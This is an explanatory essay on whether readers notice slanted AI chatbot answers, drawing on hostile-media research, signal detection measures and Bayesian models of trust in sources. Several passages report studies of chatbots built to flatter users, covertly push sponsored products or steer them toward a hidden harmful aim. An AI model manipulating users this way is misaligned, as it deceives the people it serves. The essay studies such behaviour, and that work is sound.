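# How an audience's beliefs and norms affect whether slanted AI output is noticed

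## What it means for slanted output to go unnoticed

People now use chatbots, writing assistants and AI search summaries to answer many of the questions they once took to newspapers, friends or shop staff. Some of the answers favour one side of a dispute, and many readers do not comment on it. Research on this draws on older studies of news bias, in which readers with different politics regularly disagree about which reports are biased. It is still unclear how much readers' own beliefs, and the norms of the people around them, determine whether they notice a slant.

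In an invented example, a city is about to vote on a cap on rent increases, and a resident asks a chatbot whether the cap is a good idea. The answer has three paragraphs about tenants elsewhere who kept their homes because of such caps. It has one sentence about the worry that landlords will build less, which it attributes to property developers. Every statement in the answer is true. An opponent of the cap finds it as one-sided as a campaign leaflet, but a supporter considers it a fair summary.

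In the example, everyone sees the same answer, but real chatbots do not reliably give different users the same answer. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared ten models on ten political topics across three countries and found that their stance changed with the user's choice of terms, political premises in the question, and any ideology the user declared. A supporter and an opponent who each typed their own question might well get different answers. A study of who notices slant therefore has to show everyone the same text, or at least record what each person saw.

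### Slant, noticing, belief and norm

Slant is a consistent tilt towards one side in what an output selects, omits, stresses or asserts. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, illustrate this with three reports of a 2003 battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra. Fox News opened with US forces killing at least 54 Iraqis while fending off ambushes. The New York Times opened with American commanders calling the deaths a lesson to insurgents, and with Iraqis disputing the toll. Al Jazeera's English site reported that the commanders had no proof, and that the only corpses at the local hospital were civilians'. The three outlets covered the same events but differed in what they left out, in their wording and in how much credit they gave the army's account.

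*Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014), a later survey of the theory, defines bias as a relation between two ways of reporting. Loosely, reporting policy A is to the right of policy B if a reader who thought she was getting B would move rightward on receiving A. On this definition, "unbiased" has a clear meaning only in special cases. The "neutral" text in an experiment is thus a comparison text that somebody chose, and a critic can always question that choice.

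The definition also describes a reader who is unaware of the policy. A reader who knows about it can sometimes correct for it. If a newspaper always adds five points to one candidate's poll numbers, a reader who knows this can subtract five. Omission is harder to correct for, because a reader can know that something is missing without knowing what it was.

Trained judges disagree about slant too. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (Hinterreiter, 2026), three researchers marked the biased words in short news statements. In one passage about abortion and the US midterm elections, all three marked "Team Blue made a risky bet", two marked "curdling" (of the economy), and one marked "on abortion rights". Their agreement was 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When a study scores readers against an expert standard, some apparent misses are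 cases where readers disagree with the experts about what is biased.

Here, a person notices slant if they say, when asked, that an output or system was slanted. This definition is deliberately minimal because people can partly notice slant. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, interviewed people who had talked to a chatbot built to manipulate them, with on-screen labels naming its tactics. One participant described "the feeling that it was trying to push me" without knowing how, and found that the labels made it more apparent. Whether such a person counts as having noticed depends on how the researcher words the question. Being asked also makes people think about bias, so measured rates of noticing are probably higher than rates in ordinary use.

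Prior belief is what a person thought about the topic before seeing the output. Aligned readers have prior beliefs that match the direction of the slant, and opposed readers have prior beliefs that go against it. A community norm is what a person's group treats as ordinary, acceptable or beyond dispute, whether or not that person agrees.

Beliefs and norms usually occur together, so they are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes what people think ought to be done from what they believe others think ought to be done, and notes that often only their beliefs about others affect behaviour. In its example, landlords all told an interviewer that they would rent to an unmarried couple, but estimated that only half of other landlords would. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance, where a norm appears to be in force although few people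 privately hold the belief behind it.

According to a 1938 account quoted by Gentzkow and Shapiro, newspaper editors in the American South all personally opposed mob violence, but almost all their editorials condoned lynching because the papers depended on the goodwill of readers who accepted it. The evidence is anecdotal and concerns writers rather than readers, but it shows how much a person's private beliefs can differ from the norm they work under.

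A dissenter in the rent example might belong to a tenants' association where everyone takes the cap for granted, yet privately expect it to backfire. If her own beliefs determine whether she notices slant, she should react to the chatbot's answer as the opponent did, but if her group's norms determine it, the answer should sound to her like the way people normally talk about rent. Studies that sort readers only by party or opinion cannot separate these possibilities, because most people in such samples hold roughly the views of their group.

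### Slant, noticing and influence as separate questions

Whether AI output was slanted, whether the reader noticed, and whether it changed what the reader thought or did are separate questions that discussions of biased AI often conflate. Researchers have to compare outputs to measure slant, and ask readers to learn whether they noticed it. To measure influence, they also need a group of similar people who saw a neutral version, because nobody can observe what a given reader would have thought had they seen that version instead.

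The table applies the distinction to the slanted answer about rent.

| | View of the cap changed | View of the cap did not change |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader says the answer was slanted** | Noticed influence: the reader sees the tilt and still warms to the cap | Noticed and resisted: the reader sees the tilt and discounts it |
| **Reader does not say so** | Unnoticed influence: the reader warms to the cap and thinks the answer was fair | Unnoticed slant without influence: the reader misses the tilt and keeps the same view |

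A low rate of noticing does not show which cell people are in. In the shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 22.3% of people whose chatbot pushed sponsored products reported any bias, and 14.6% did when the chatbot concealed the push. Most of these shoppers belong somewhere in the bottom row, but only a comparison with shoppers who had a neutral assistant can show how many of them bought something they would not have bought otherwise.

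People can also resist slanted output better without reporting more of it. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people did two tasks with a chatbot that at set points flattered them, favoured brands or steered them in other ways. Participants could flag suspicious turns, and 80% flagged none. A warning that appeared at the moment of steering cut the share of steered recommendations people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%, but people who saw it did not flag more turns. Each group had only about thirty people, and following a recommendation is a loose measure of influence because some people would have chosen the same thing anyway.

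People can distrust a source and still be persuaded by it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which people read short messages implying that ChatGPT favoured the party they opposed, then discussed a mistaken belief with it. The messages reduced the correction of that belief by 28%, so most of the effect remained. The model was instructed to stay truthful, so the experiment tests suspicion of a source more than recognition of slanted text.

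Smith and colleagues report a much stronger protective effect. Among 488 people taking advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, those who saw live disclosures of its tactics shifted 78% less towards that aim and rated the advice as more biased. The disclosures both announced and explained the tactics and the hidden incentive, so the result does not isolate the effect of noticing. It still rules out the general claim that noticing and resistance are unrelated.

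### Telling sharp eyes from suspicion

Suppose 70% of opponents call the rent answer slanted and only 30% of supporters do. Opponents may be better at spotting slant, or they may call everything on the subject slanted. The hostile media effect, in which people on opposite sides each see the same coverage as biased against them, makes the second explanation a serious possibility. To tell the two apart, researchers must also have both groups judge a neutral answer on the same subject.

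The hit rate is the share of people shown slanted output who say it is slanted, and the false-alarm rate is the share of people shown the neutral control who say the same. Researchers can use signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology for studying how people pick a signal out of noise, to calculate two separate measures from these rates: people's ability to tell slanted output from neutral output, and their readiness to call output slanted.

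In the theory, each output gives a reader an impression of slant, which can be weak or strong. The strength of these impressions follows one bell curve for neutral outputs and another, centered on a stronger impression, for slanted outputs. The reader calls an output slanted when the impression is stronger than some threshold. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. The criterion, written c, is the position of the reader's threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A reader with a high c calls an output slanted only when it seems very slanted.

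Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, use these formulas to study judgments of true and false headlines, and they carry over directly:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −(z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)) / 2

The function z converts a percentage into the point on a standard bell curve below which that percentage of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z of 50% is 0, z of 84% is about 1, and z of 16% is about −1. Because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, Hubeny and colleagues replace a rate of 0% with 1/(2N) and a rate of 100% with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of judgments. With twenty judgments, a rate of 0% becomes 2.5%.

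Here are invented figures for the two audiences in the rent example.

| Readers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(hit rate) | z(false-alarm rate) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 30% | 20% | −0.52 | −0.84 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Opposed | 70% | 60% | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.27 | −0.39 |

Sensitivity, the z-score of the hit rate minus the z-score of the false-alarm rate, is 0.32 for aligned readers (−0.52 minus −0.84) and 0.27 for opposed readers (0.52 minus 0.25). Opposed readers flag more than twice as much of the slanted text but are no better at telling it from neutral text. If half the outputs were slanted and half neutral, each group would be right 55% of the time, aligned readers mostly by passing neutral texts and opposed readers mostly by flagging slanted ones. The groups differ mainly in their criterion, which is how much evidence they need before calling a text slanted. It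 is 0.68 for aligned readers and −0.39 for opposed readers. Hit rates alone would not show that the groups differ in criterion rather than sensitivity.

In *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, people judged whether politicians' statements were true. Agreeing politically with a statement made them more ready to call it true (an effect of about 0.66) but only slightly better at telling true from false (about 0.08). Hubeny and colleagues also found that Democrats and Republicans applied a lower threshold for accepting headlines that suited their side. The size of that gap did not correlate with how strongly people identified with those who shared their views. Personal belief may therefore matter more than attachment to a group, though identification with like-minded people is a poor measure of a community's norms.

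Judging slant is a different task from judging truth, and the results of the one direct test on slanted wording are more mixed. Hinterreiter asked 214 Americans to click on the biased words in short statements about abortion. Average sensitivity was 1.08, well above chance, but participants found only about a third of the words that experts had marked. Sensitivity fell among both liberals and conservatives when a statement matched their politics. Liberals rated statements that matched their politics as somewhat more biased overall, but were worse at locating the biased words in them. An audience's beliefs can therefore reduce its ability to see slant as well as change its willingness to complain, and an overall rating of bias may not distinguish the two.

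### A strong and a weak form of the claim

The notice threshold is the strength of slant at which a given audience begins to reliably tell slanted output from neutral output. Finding it requires testing several strengths of slant, because a single pair of texts shows only how well the audience detects slant at one strength.

The strong form of the claim is that readers' beliefs and their community's assumptions determine how much slant goes unnoticed, and that the text itself matters little. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) counts against this. In 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 Americans, Democrats and Republicans alike judged nearly all of 24 language models to lean towards Democratic views. The raters compared answers side by side and were told to assess slant, which is easier than spotting it unprompted. Even so, opposing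 partisans could hardly agree so widely if their judgments depended only on their own beliefs and norms. Hinterreiter's readers also gave higher bias ratings to the statements that experts had rated as more biased.

In the weak form of the claim, the audience shifts the threshold for noticing slant, but the strength and style of the slant also matter. This version is more plausible and harder to refute. A study large enough to detect a modest difference would count against it if aligned and opposed readers showed the same sensitivity at every strength of slant, even if their criteria differed. The two audiences in the invented example differ greatly in how often they say "slanted" but hardly at all in how well they distinguish slanted answers from neutral ones, so their figures support neither form. A difference in criterion still matters in practice, because a developer who relies on complaints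 would hear mostly from opposed readers, including many who were complaining about neutral answers.

Researchers need to test the effects of belief and norms separately for both forms, because a difference between Democrats and Republicans could come from either. To show the effect of a community norm, they would have to study people who, like the dissenting tenant, disagree with their community, or compare people who share an opinion but live in communities that treat different things as settled.

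## How opposing audiences judge the same news report

Psychologists have studied disagreements like the one over the rent answer since the 1950s, first with messages about alcohol and later with television news and newspaper articles. They usually give people on opposite sides the same material and compare their judgments.

### Messages about alcohol prohibition

In the early 1950s Oklahoma still banned the production and sale of spirits. Jackman and Sherif, in *Group processes and communication on the Prohibition Issue*, count five failed attempts after 1907 to repeal the ban. Its supporters were called "drys" and its opponents "wets", and each side had its own organisations.

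Carl Hovland, O. J. Harvey and Muzafer Sherif used the dispute over prohibition in *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Reactions to Communication and Attitude Change* (1957). They recruited committed supporters of prohibition ("drys") through temperance and church groups, a much smaller number of committed opponents ("wets") through personal contacts, and a larger group of students with mostly moderate views. Participants marked the statements about prohibition they accepted and those they rejected. They then heard a dry, wet or moderately wet message from an unnamed speaker.

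The moderately wet message is the most informative, because people could hear it as leaning either way. According to the summary of the results in Choo (1960), *Communicator-Credibility and Communication-Discrepancy as Determinants of Opinion Change*, listeners whose own position was close to the message thought it was even closer than it was, while those whose position was far away thought it was more extreme than it was. People near the message's position also tended to call it fair, and people far from it tended to call it propaganda.

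Hovland and his colleagues called the first distortion assimilation and the second contrast. Both terms come from laboratory work on physical judgments. For example, people who have just lifted a very heavy weight judge other weights to be lighter than they otherwise would. Sherif, Taub and Hovland, in *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments*, give an example of a reference point pulling a judgment towards it. Someone who expects peaceful atomic power in five years may move to six or seven after hearing that experts expect it to take at least ten. Under other conditions, the same person might reject the experts' figure and hold the original view more firmly.

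Whether a message produces assimilation or contrast depends partly on how many positions a person can tolerate. Sherif, in *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes* (1960), defines the latitude of acceptance as the position someone finds most acceptable plus any others they accept. The latitude of rejection is the position they find most objectionable plus any others they object to. Two supporters of a rent cap might both prefer the same proposal, but one might also accept a looser cap while the other regards it as a betrayal. A survey that records only their favourite position would not show this difference.

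In the month before the 1956 US presidential election, Sherif asked 406 students which of nine statements they accepted and which they rejected. The statements ranged from calling a Republican victory "absolutely essential" to saying the same of a Democratic one. Most students with strong views on either side rejected more statements than they accepted, while students at the midpoint, as a group, accepted and rejected equal numbers. A strong partisan therefore sees few positions as reasonable and many as hostile.

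In an earlier experiment that Sherif also describes, 300 students, about a third of them Black, sorted 114 statements about the social position of Black Americans by how favourable they were. Students with strong views put a disproportionate number of statements in the category furthest from their own position. They mostly shifted the middling, ambiguous statements and left those that clearly took a side in place. If slanted text works the same way, readers' beliefs should matter more when the slant is mild than when it is obvious.

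In the prohibition study, listeners far from the message's position also changed their opinions less than listeners close to it. Sherif argued that people who assimilate a message are more open to its content. If so, a reader who already leans the same way as a slanted answer is both less likely to object to it and more likely to be moved further by it. Choo cautions that people at the extremes may differ from moderates in ways other than their distance from the message, and that an unnamed speaker is easy to dismiss as biased. In other experiments, with authoritative sources and topics people cared less about, opinions changed more when the message was further from the listener's own view. A reader who disagrees with a chatbot's slant but trusts it as an expert may therefore be less protected from its influence than the prohibition supporters in Oklahoma were.

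Sherif thought that attitudes come largely from the norms of the groups people identify with. He proposed measuring each member of a group, including dissenters, against the range of positions the group treats as acceptable. He also suggested that a community might lack the categories to make a distinction. Where nobody recognises shades of opinion on an issue, people can sort a statement only as similar to the prevailing view or different from it. Community norms would then affect what people notice, since even a private dissenter might have no ready way to describe a mild slant. The prohibition study could not test this, because most of the committed drys came from dry organisations, so their own beliefs matched their group's norms.

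### Television coverage of the Beirut massacre

In September 1982, after Israeli forces moved into West Beirut, Lebanese Christian militiamen killed civilians in the Sabra and Chatilla refugee camps. People disagreed bitterly about how much responsibility Israel bore. For *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper recruited 144 Stanford students within six weeks of the events, some of them from pro-Arab and pro-Israeli student associations. Of these students, 68 described themselves as pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab, and 49 as having mixed or neutral feelings. On average, the pro-Israeli students assigned Israel 22% of the responsibility for the massacre, and the pro-Arab students assigned it 57%.

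All the students watched the same 36 minutes of news, made up of six segments from the networks ABC, CBS and NBC, and then answered questions about the coverage. Most watched in small groups that included people from different sides.

| Judgment of the coverage | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
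| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |
| Editors' personal views (1 = anti-Israel, 9 = pro-Israel) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

Each side thought the coverage favoured the other, a pattern called the hostile media effect. The two sides' overall ratings differed by 3.8 points on a nine-point scale, or about 2.3 standard deviations, estimated from the test statistic that Vallone and colleagues report. The percentages in the table are viewers' estimates, and the researchers did not count the references.

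The result seems to conflict with partisans' tendency to find support for their views in whatever they read. In an earlier experiment by Charles Lord, Ross and Lepper, advocates and opponents of capital punishment read the same two studies, which had mixed results, and each group became more convinced that it was right. Vallone and colleagues argue that this habit can also produce the hostile media effect. People who have spent years accepting evidence for their side and picking apart evidence against it come to believe that nearly all the good evidence supports them. A report that gives the two sides equal weight then looks distorted to them.

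In this explanation, both sides can agree on what a programme contained but disagree about whether it was fair, because they judge it by different standards. The researchers also proposed a second mechanism, in which the two sides perceive or remember different content. The estimates of favourable and unfavourable references support this second mechanism, as do the predictions about neutral viewers, since partisans would presumably have preferred to think that neutral viewers would be persuaded to their side.

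To separate the effect of differing standards from that of differing perceptions of content, Vallone and colleagues compared partisans' ratings of bias while statistically holding constant the content they said they had seen. The gap between the sides remained large, so a pro-Israeli and a pro-Arab student who reported the same mix of references would still tend to disagree about whether the coverage was fair. The researchers concluded that both mechanisms contributed, but how much each contributed is uncertain. Viewers' estimates were rough, and adjusting for a rough measure removes only part of the difference in perceived content, which would make differing standards look more important than they are. Viewers who were already angry about the coverage might also have reported more hostile references because of their anger. The researchers acknowledged that they could not tell whether partisans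 had paid attention to different things or remembered them differently.

Partisans on both sides who said they knew more about the conflict saw more bias against their own side, with correlations of 0.31 among pro-Israeli students and 0.41 among pro-Arab students. Vallone and colleagues suggest that people who know more can think of more facts that the programme should have included. Such knowledge should help readers notice omissions in a slanted AI answer, but it could equally lead them to complain about a balanced one, because any short answer leaves out most of what an expert knows. More knowledgeable students were also more emotionally involved, so the study cannot fully separate the effects of knowledge and involvement.

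The effect does not appear everywhere. Three days before the 1980 US presidential election, the same researchers telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66% said that the media had generally been fair. Among those who saw favouritism, 89% said it went against their preferred candidate. After the election, the researchers asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate particular articles, and they showed no general tendency to see bias against their own side. Few of these people felt strongly about either candidate, and the election was over. Many questions people ask chatbots probably arouse even less feeling, so readers who disagree with a slanted answer may not be especially alert to the slant.

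Later research found a typical effect well below the Beirut figure. In a 2011 meta-analysis of 34 studies, Glenn Hansen and Hyunjung Kim found an average correlation of about 0.3, or a difference of roughly 0.6 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. The effect was larger among people who were more involved in the issue, but people with low involvement still showed it. The Beirut study showed committed students coverage of a recent massacre, which is close to ideal for producing the effect.

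### The same text as a newspaper article and as a student essay

In *Mapping Boundaries of the Hostile Media Effect* (2004), Albert Gunther and Kathleen Schmitt gave supporters and opponents of genetically modified food the same text about it, presented to some as a newspaper article and to others as a student's essay. Partisans who thought it came from a newspaper judged it biased against their side. This hostile media effect disappeared among those who thought a student had written it, and people on both sides tended to find the essay's arguments favourable to their own view.

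Gunther and Schmitt attribute the difference to the size of a newspaper's audience. Partisans reading an article worry about its effect on other readers, so they look for anything that might mislead them. Few people will see a student's essay, so partisans have less reason to be defensive and, as usual, interpret the mixed evidence as supporting their own side. But the article and the essay also have different kinds of authors, and readers may suspect a journalist of an agenda that they would not attribute to a student. In a 2006 experiment, Gunther and Janice Liebhart varied the author and the audience size separately and found that both mattered.

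It is unclear which of these a chatbot's answer resembles. Users read the answer in private, after asking their own question, and it often sounds like advice from a knowledgeable acquaintance. But a large company built the chatbot, which answers the same kinds of questions for a vast number of other people. Someone who asks about a rent cap while deciding how to vote may think only about the answer in front of them. The same person might react very differently after reading a news story about how the chatbot answers everyone's questions on rent.

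If people mostly treat chatbots as private advisers, the student essay result better predicts how they will react, and supporters and opponents might each see a mixed answer as friendly to their side. They would then raise fewer false alarms but might also miss some real slant. If people treat chatbots as mass media, partisans on both sides should complain about balanced answers, as they do about balanced news. Researchers could test this by showing everyone the same answer, telling half of them that the chatbot wrote it for them personally and the other half that it gives all users this answer. People who rate chatbot answers for a survey, as in the Polarization Research Lab's comparison of 24 models, may already think of the chatbot as addressing the public, so they might judge its answers more harshly than ordinary users would.

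The outlet's name also matters when the type of publication stays the same. Matthew Baum and Phil Gussin (2008) gave people an identical report on the 2004 US presidential election, labelled as coming from CNN, Fox News or an invented station, and found that the label changed how much bias they saw. Readers had used the outlet's reputation to judge the report.

Scott Reid (2012) showed students who supported the Democrats a polemical attack on their own party. The more politically extreme students saw less bias in it when it was attributed to a Democratic organisation, and more when it was attributed to a pro-Republican one. The text and the students' prior beliefs were the same under both labels, so the difference must come from who they thought had written it. This fits the way groups commonly tolerate criticism from members that they would resent from outsiders. The result is closer to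 an effect of community norms than anything in the Beirut study, but it does not isolate them, because the students may also have inferred that a Democratic author meant well or knew the party better.

### When both sides can see the slant

The experiments with balanced material are all limited as evidence about unnoticed slant. They show partisans finding hostility in coverage that other people consider fair, which suggests that opponents detect too much slant but does not show that supporters detect too little. In signal detection terms, the experiments mostly concern false alarms. Because they include no version with a known slant, they cannot distinguish a greater readiness to call coverage slanted (a lower criterion) from a better ability to tell slanted coverage from balanced coverage (higher sensitivity).

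The Beirut study comes close to including a supportive audience only if its neutral viewers judged the coverage accurately, which is questionable. They gave it an average of 3.8, which is on the anti-Israeli side of fair. If that was accurate, the pro-Arab students saw coverage slanted in their favour as slanted against them. Vallone and colleagues advise against this reading. American opinion at the time generally favoured Israel, so students who called themselves neutral may have leaned that way without realising it. The neutral students who knew more about the conflict also gave ratings about midway between those of the two partisan groups.

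Experiments with openly one-sided material give better evidence about supporters. Supporters and opponents usually agree on which way an article leans, but supporters think it leans less. Researchers call this the relative hostile media effect, and Gunther and colleagues found it in 2001 with news coverage of laboratory research on primates.

When supporters and opponents judge a text differently, comparing both with a neutral group helps show which side is misjudging it. Lauren Feldman's *Partisan Differences in Opinionated News Perceptions* (2011) compared how partisans and non-partisans judged openly opinionated television hosts. People who agreed with a host saw less bias in that host than non-partisans did, and opponents saw the most, so excess suspicion among opponents cannot explain the whole difference. The gap between supporters and opponents was at least as large as it was for ordinary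 news.

In a study of abortion coverage, Glass and colleagues (2000) also found that people with more extreme views sometimes rated biased articles as fair, but only when the bias was against the other side. Assimilation might explain this, since a one-sided message that seems close to a reader's own position would sound like a reasonable statement of the facts. Another explanation is that people have good reason to think a source is accurate when it agrees with what they already believe.

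These findings support the claim that agreement makes slant harder to notice, but most of them rely on ratings of bias or fairness, which are ambiguous. A supporter of the rent cap might realise that the chatbot's answer favours the cap and still not call it biased, because "biased" is also an accusation and she thinks the evidence favours the cap too. Asking her which side the answer favours, and separately whether it is fair, would show whether she missed the slant or approved of it. Hinterreiter's word-marking task partly avoids this problem because it asks readers to locate the slant. Both liberals and conservatives did worse on it when a statement matched their politics.

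An audience's beliefs also matter less when the slant is strong. In a 1998 study of newspaper readers, Russell Dalton, Paul Beck and Robert Huckfeldt found that people were best at recognising their paper's political position when it was clear. When it was unclear, readers' own partisanship dominated their judgments. This matches the sorting experiment that Sherif described. It suggests that an aligned audience has a higher notice threshold than a neutral one but will still recognise a strong enough slant. The answer about the rent cap has the kind of mild, deniable slant that supporters would be most likely to miss.

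## Why a source that agrees with its audience seems unbiased

People who agree with an opinionated television host see less bias in the host than neutral viewers do, and people tend to rate a chatbot as unbiased when it agrees with them. A reader who wanted only the truth and reasoned perfectly well could make the same judgment, so wishful thinking is not the only possible explanation. Gentzkow and Shapiro based their 2006 economic model of media bias on this point.

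### Judging a source by its reports

Readers can seldom check a news report themselves, so they judge a source partly by how plausible its reports are. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's example, a newspaper reports that scientists have achieved cold fusion. A reader who thinks this very unlikely will reasonably conclude that the newspaper has bad information or bad judgment.

A simplified version of the model shows the arithmetic. A question has two possible answers, L and R. A good source always reports the true answer, while a poor source picks one by tossing a coin. The reader thinks the source is equally likely to be good or poor, and she is 80% sure that the answer is L. She therefore expects a good source to report L 80% of the time and a poor one to report it 50% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

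P(good, after a report of L) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.65 ≈ 62%

P(good, after a report of R) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.10 / 0.35 ≈ 29%

The same rule shows how each report changes her confidence in L itself.

| Confidence in L beforehand | Chance the source is good, after L | Chance the source is good, after R | Confidence in L, after L | Confidence in L, after R |
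|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 80% | 62% | 29% | 92% | 57% |
| 95% | 66% | 9% | 98% | 86% |

The reader is reasoning correctly, because agreement is evidence of quality given what she believes. Before she reads anything, she expects a report of L with 65% probability and a report of R with 35% probability. Weighted by those probabilities, her two possible assessments of the source average 50%, the same as her initial assessment, so her test is not biased in favour of sources that agree with her.

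But her judgment of a source is only as accurate as her starting belief. If the true answer is R, she will think less of a good source that reports it than of a poor one that happens to report L. A reader who is 80% sure of R will instead think less of a source that reports L. After the same report of L, the first reader can put the chance that its source is good at 62% and the second at 29%, even though both reason carefully.

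The last column shows that distrust protects the reader only partly. After a report of R, the reader who was 80% sure of L thinks the source is probably poor, yet her confidence in L still falls to 57% because she cannot rule out that the source is good.

### Why sources slant towards their readers

In the full model, a high-quality source always learns the truth and reports it. An ordinary source has evidence that is right only some of the time, can report whatever it likes, and wants readers to think it is high-quality.

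Suppose an ordinary firm's evidence is right 90% of the time and its readers are 80% sure of L. Readers would expect an honest ordinary firm to report L 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and a high-quality firm, whose evidence is always right, to report it 80% of the time. A report of L would therefore make readers slightly more confident that a firm is high-quality, which gives the ordinary firm a reason to report L more often than its evidence warrants. If readers never learn the truth, Gentzkow and Shapiro's formula implies that the ordinary firm reports L in about 23% of the cases where its evidence points to R, just enough to match the high-quality firm's 80%.

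At that point a report of L no longer improves the firm's reputation, because both kinds of firm make it equally often. Readers in the model know that ordinary firms slant, but they can't tell whether this firm is ordinary or which of its reports it has altered. Readers can therefore know that sources slant and still miss the slant in any given report. Nobody in the model wants slanted news. Readers want the truth and firms want only profit, and in some cases a rule forcing firms to report honestly would leave firms better off and readers no worse off.

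The incentive to pander to readers weakens when they soon find out who was right. Gentzkow and Shapiro looked at the football predictions that sports editors at the New York Times made between 1994 and 2000. A paper that pandered to its readers would have favoured the two New York teams. After allowing for the betting odds, the editors picked the Giants more often than the average team and the Jets less often, with no overall favouritism. This evidence is suggestive, not conclusive, but it fits the idea that sources pander less when their claims are soon tested. Someone who asks a chatbot about tomorrow's weather can check the answer the next day, but someone who asks about a rent cap may wait years, and people will still disagree about what the cap did.

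Survey data also fit the model. In one poll cited by Gentzkow and Shapiro, nearly 30% of conservatives said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported, compared with less than 15% of liberals. Less than 20% of conservatives and more than 35% of liberals said the same of National Public Radio. But people who enjoy hearing that they are right would give the same answers. In Lord, Ross and Lepper's capital punishment experiment, people also rated the study that supported their view as better conducted. Psychologists often cite this result as evidence of a taste for confirmation, but Gentzkow and Shapiro argue that it fits careful inference equally well.

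### Why both sides distrust a balanced source

Readers who trust sources that agree with them may think a source that favours neither side is slanted against them. In the Beirut study, partisans on both sides thought the same news coverage leaned against them.

The simplified example explains part of this. Suppose a source reports on ten unrelated questions, answering L five times and R five times, and a reader is 80% sure that the answer to each is L. Given her beliefs, a source that answers by coin toss is about nine times as likely to give these reports as a truthful one, so her estimate of the chance that the source is truthful falls from 50% to about 10%. A reader who is 80% sure of R each time reaches the same conclusion. Both reasonably distrust the balanced source, but they would consider it unreliable rather than hostile, because a poor source in this example makes its mistakes at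 random.

In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024) model readers who judge which way a source leans by comparing its reports over time with conclusions from their own experience and reflection. Those conclusions are only weakly related to the truth and lean slightly towards the reader's own side, though the reader is certain that they are unbiased.

The model measures accuracy as a correlation with the truth, and bias as a correlation with the conservative position once the truth has been taken out. Positive bias is conservative and negative bias is liberal. In the basic version, a reader's trust in a source, meaning her estimate of its accuracy, settles at:

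trust = source's accuracy + (reader's bias × source's bias) / reader's accuracy

The effect of a bias is divided by the reader's own accuracy, so a small bias can have a large effect on a reader whose judgment is weak. If she knows little about a subject, even slight agreement between a source's reports and her hunches looks like strong evidence that the source is good.

She also learns how often the truth seems to favour each side. A conservative reader finds that her own conclusions tend to be conservative. Since she is sure that she is unbiased, she infers that the truth itself tends to be conservative. Her estimate of that tendency, written γ, is her bias divided by her accuracy. If the truth actually favours neither side, the bias she sees in a source is:

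perceived bias = (source's bias − γ × trust) / √(1 − γ²)

In an invented example, two readers' own reasoning has an accuracy of 0.2. The conservative reader has a bias of 0.1, so γ is 0.5, and the liberal reader has a bias of −0.1, so γ is −0.5.

| Source | True accuracy | True bias | Conservative's trust | Conservative's perceived bias | Liberal's trust | Liberal's perceived bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
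| Balanced | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.35 | 0.6 | +0.35 |
| Conservative | 0.5 | +0.4 | 0.7 | +0.06 | 0.3 | +0.64 |

The conservative reader thinks the balanced source leans left, and the liberal reader thinks it leans right. The conservative reader also sees the conservative source as almost unbiased and trusts it more than the balanced source, even though the conservative source is less accurate. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang prove the general pattern that partisans see an unbiased source as leaning against them and a source on their own side as less biased than it is. One mistake about where the truth usually lies can therefore produce the hostile media effect and also make a source that agrees with its audience seem unbiased. Vallone and colleagues proposed much the same explanation when they argued that partisans judge coverage by different standards.

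The second model, unlike the first, assumes that readers are wrong about their own neutrality. Psychologists have good evidence that people underestimate their own biases, and the model's results still hold if readers suspect they have a small bias. The model does not explain as easily why better-informed partisans saw more bias in the Beirut coverage. If knowledge made their reasoning more accurate without changing its bias, they should have seen less. Perhaps most of what they knew came from their own side, so their bias grew along with their accuracy.

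Partisans found a text about genetically modified food hostile when it appeared as a newspaper article and friendly when it appeared as a student's essay. Neither model explains this difference, because the text and the readers' beliefs were the same in both cases. The models could explain the result only if readers started with different expectations of journalists and students, or cared about how a text affects other people.

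### What a community no longer argues about

Both models concern an individual's beliefs. A community's norms could affect whether people notice slant by changing those beliefs, since someone whose friends all favour a rent cap has some reason to think it works. Norms could also act separately, by setting which subjects people expect to have two sides.

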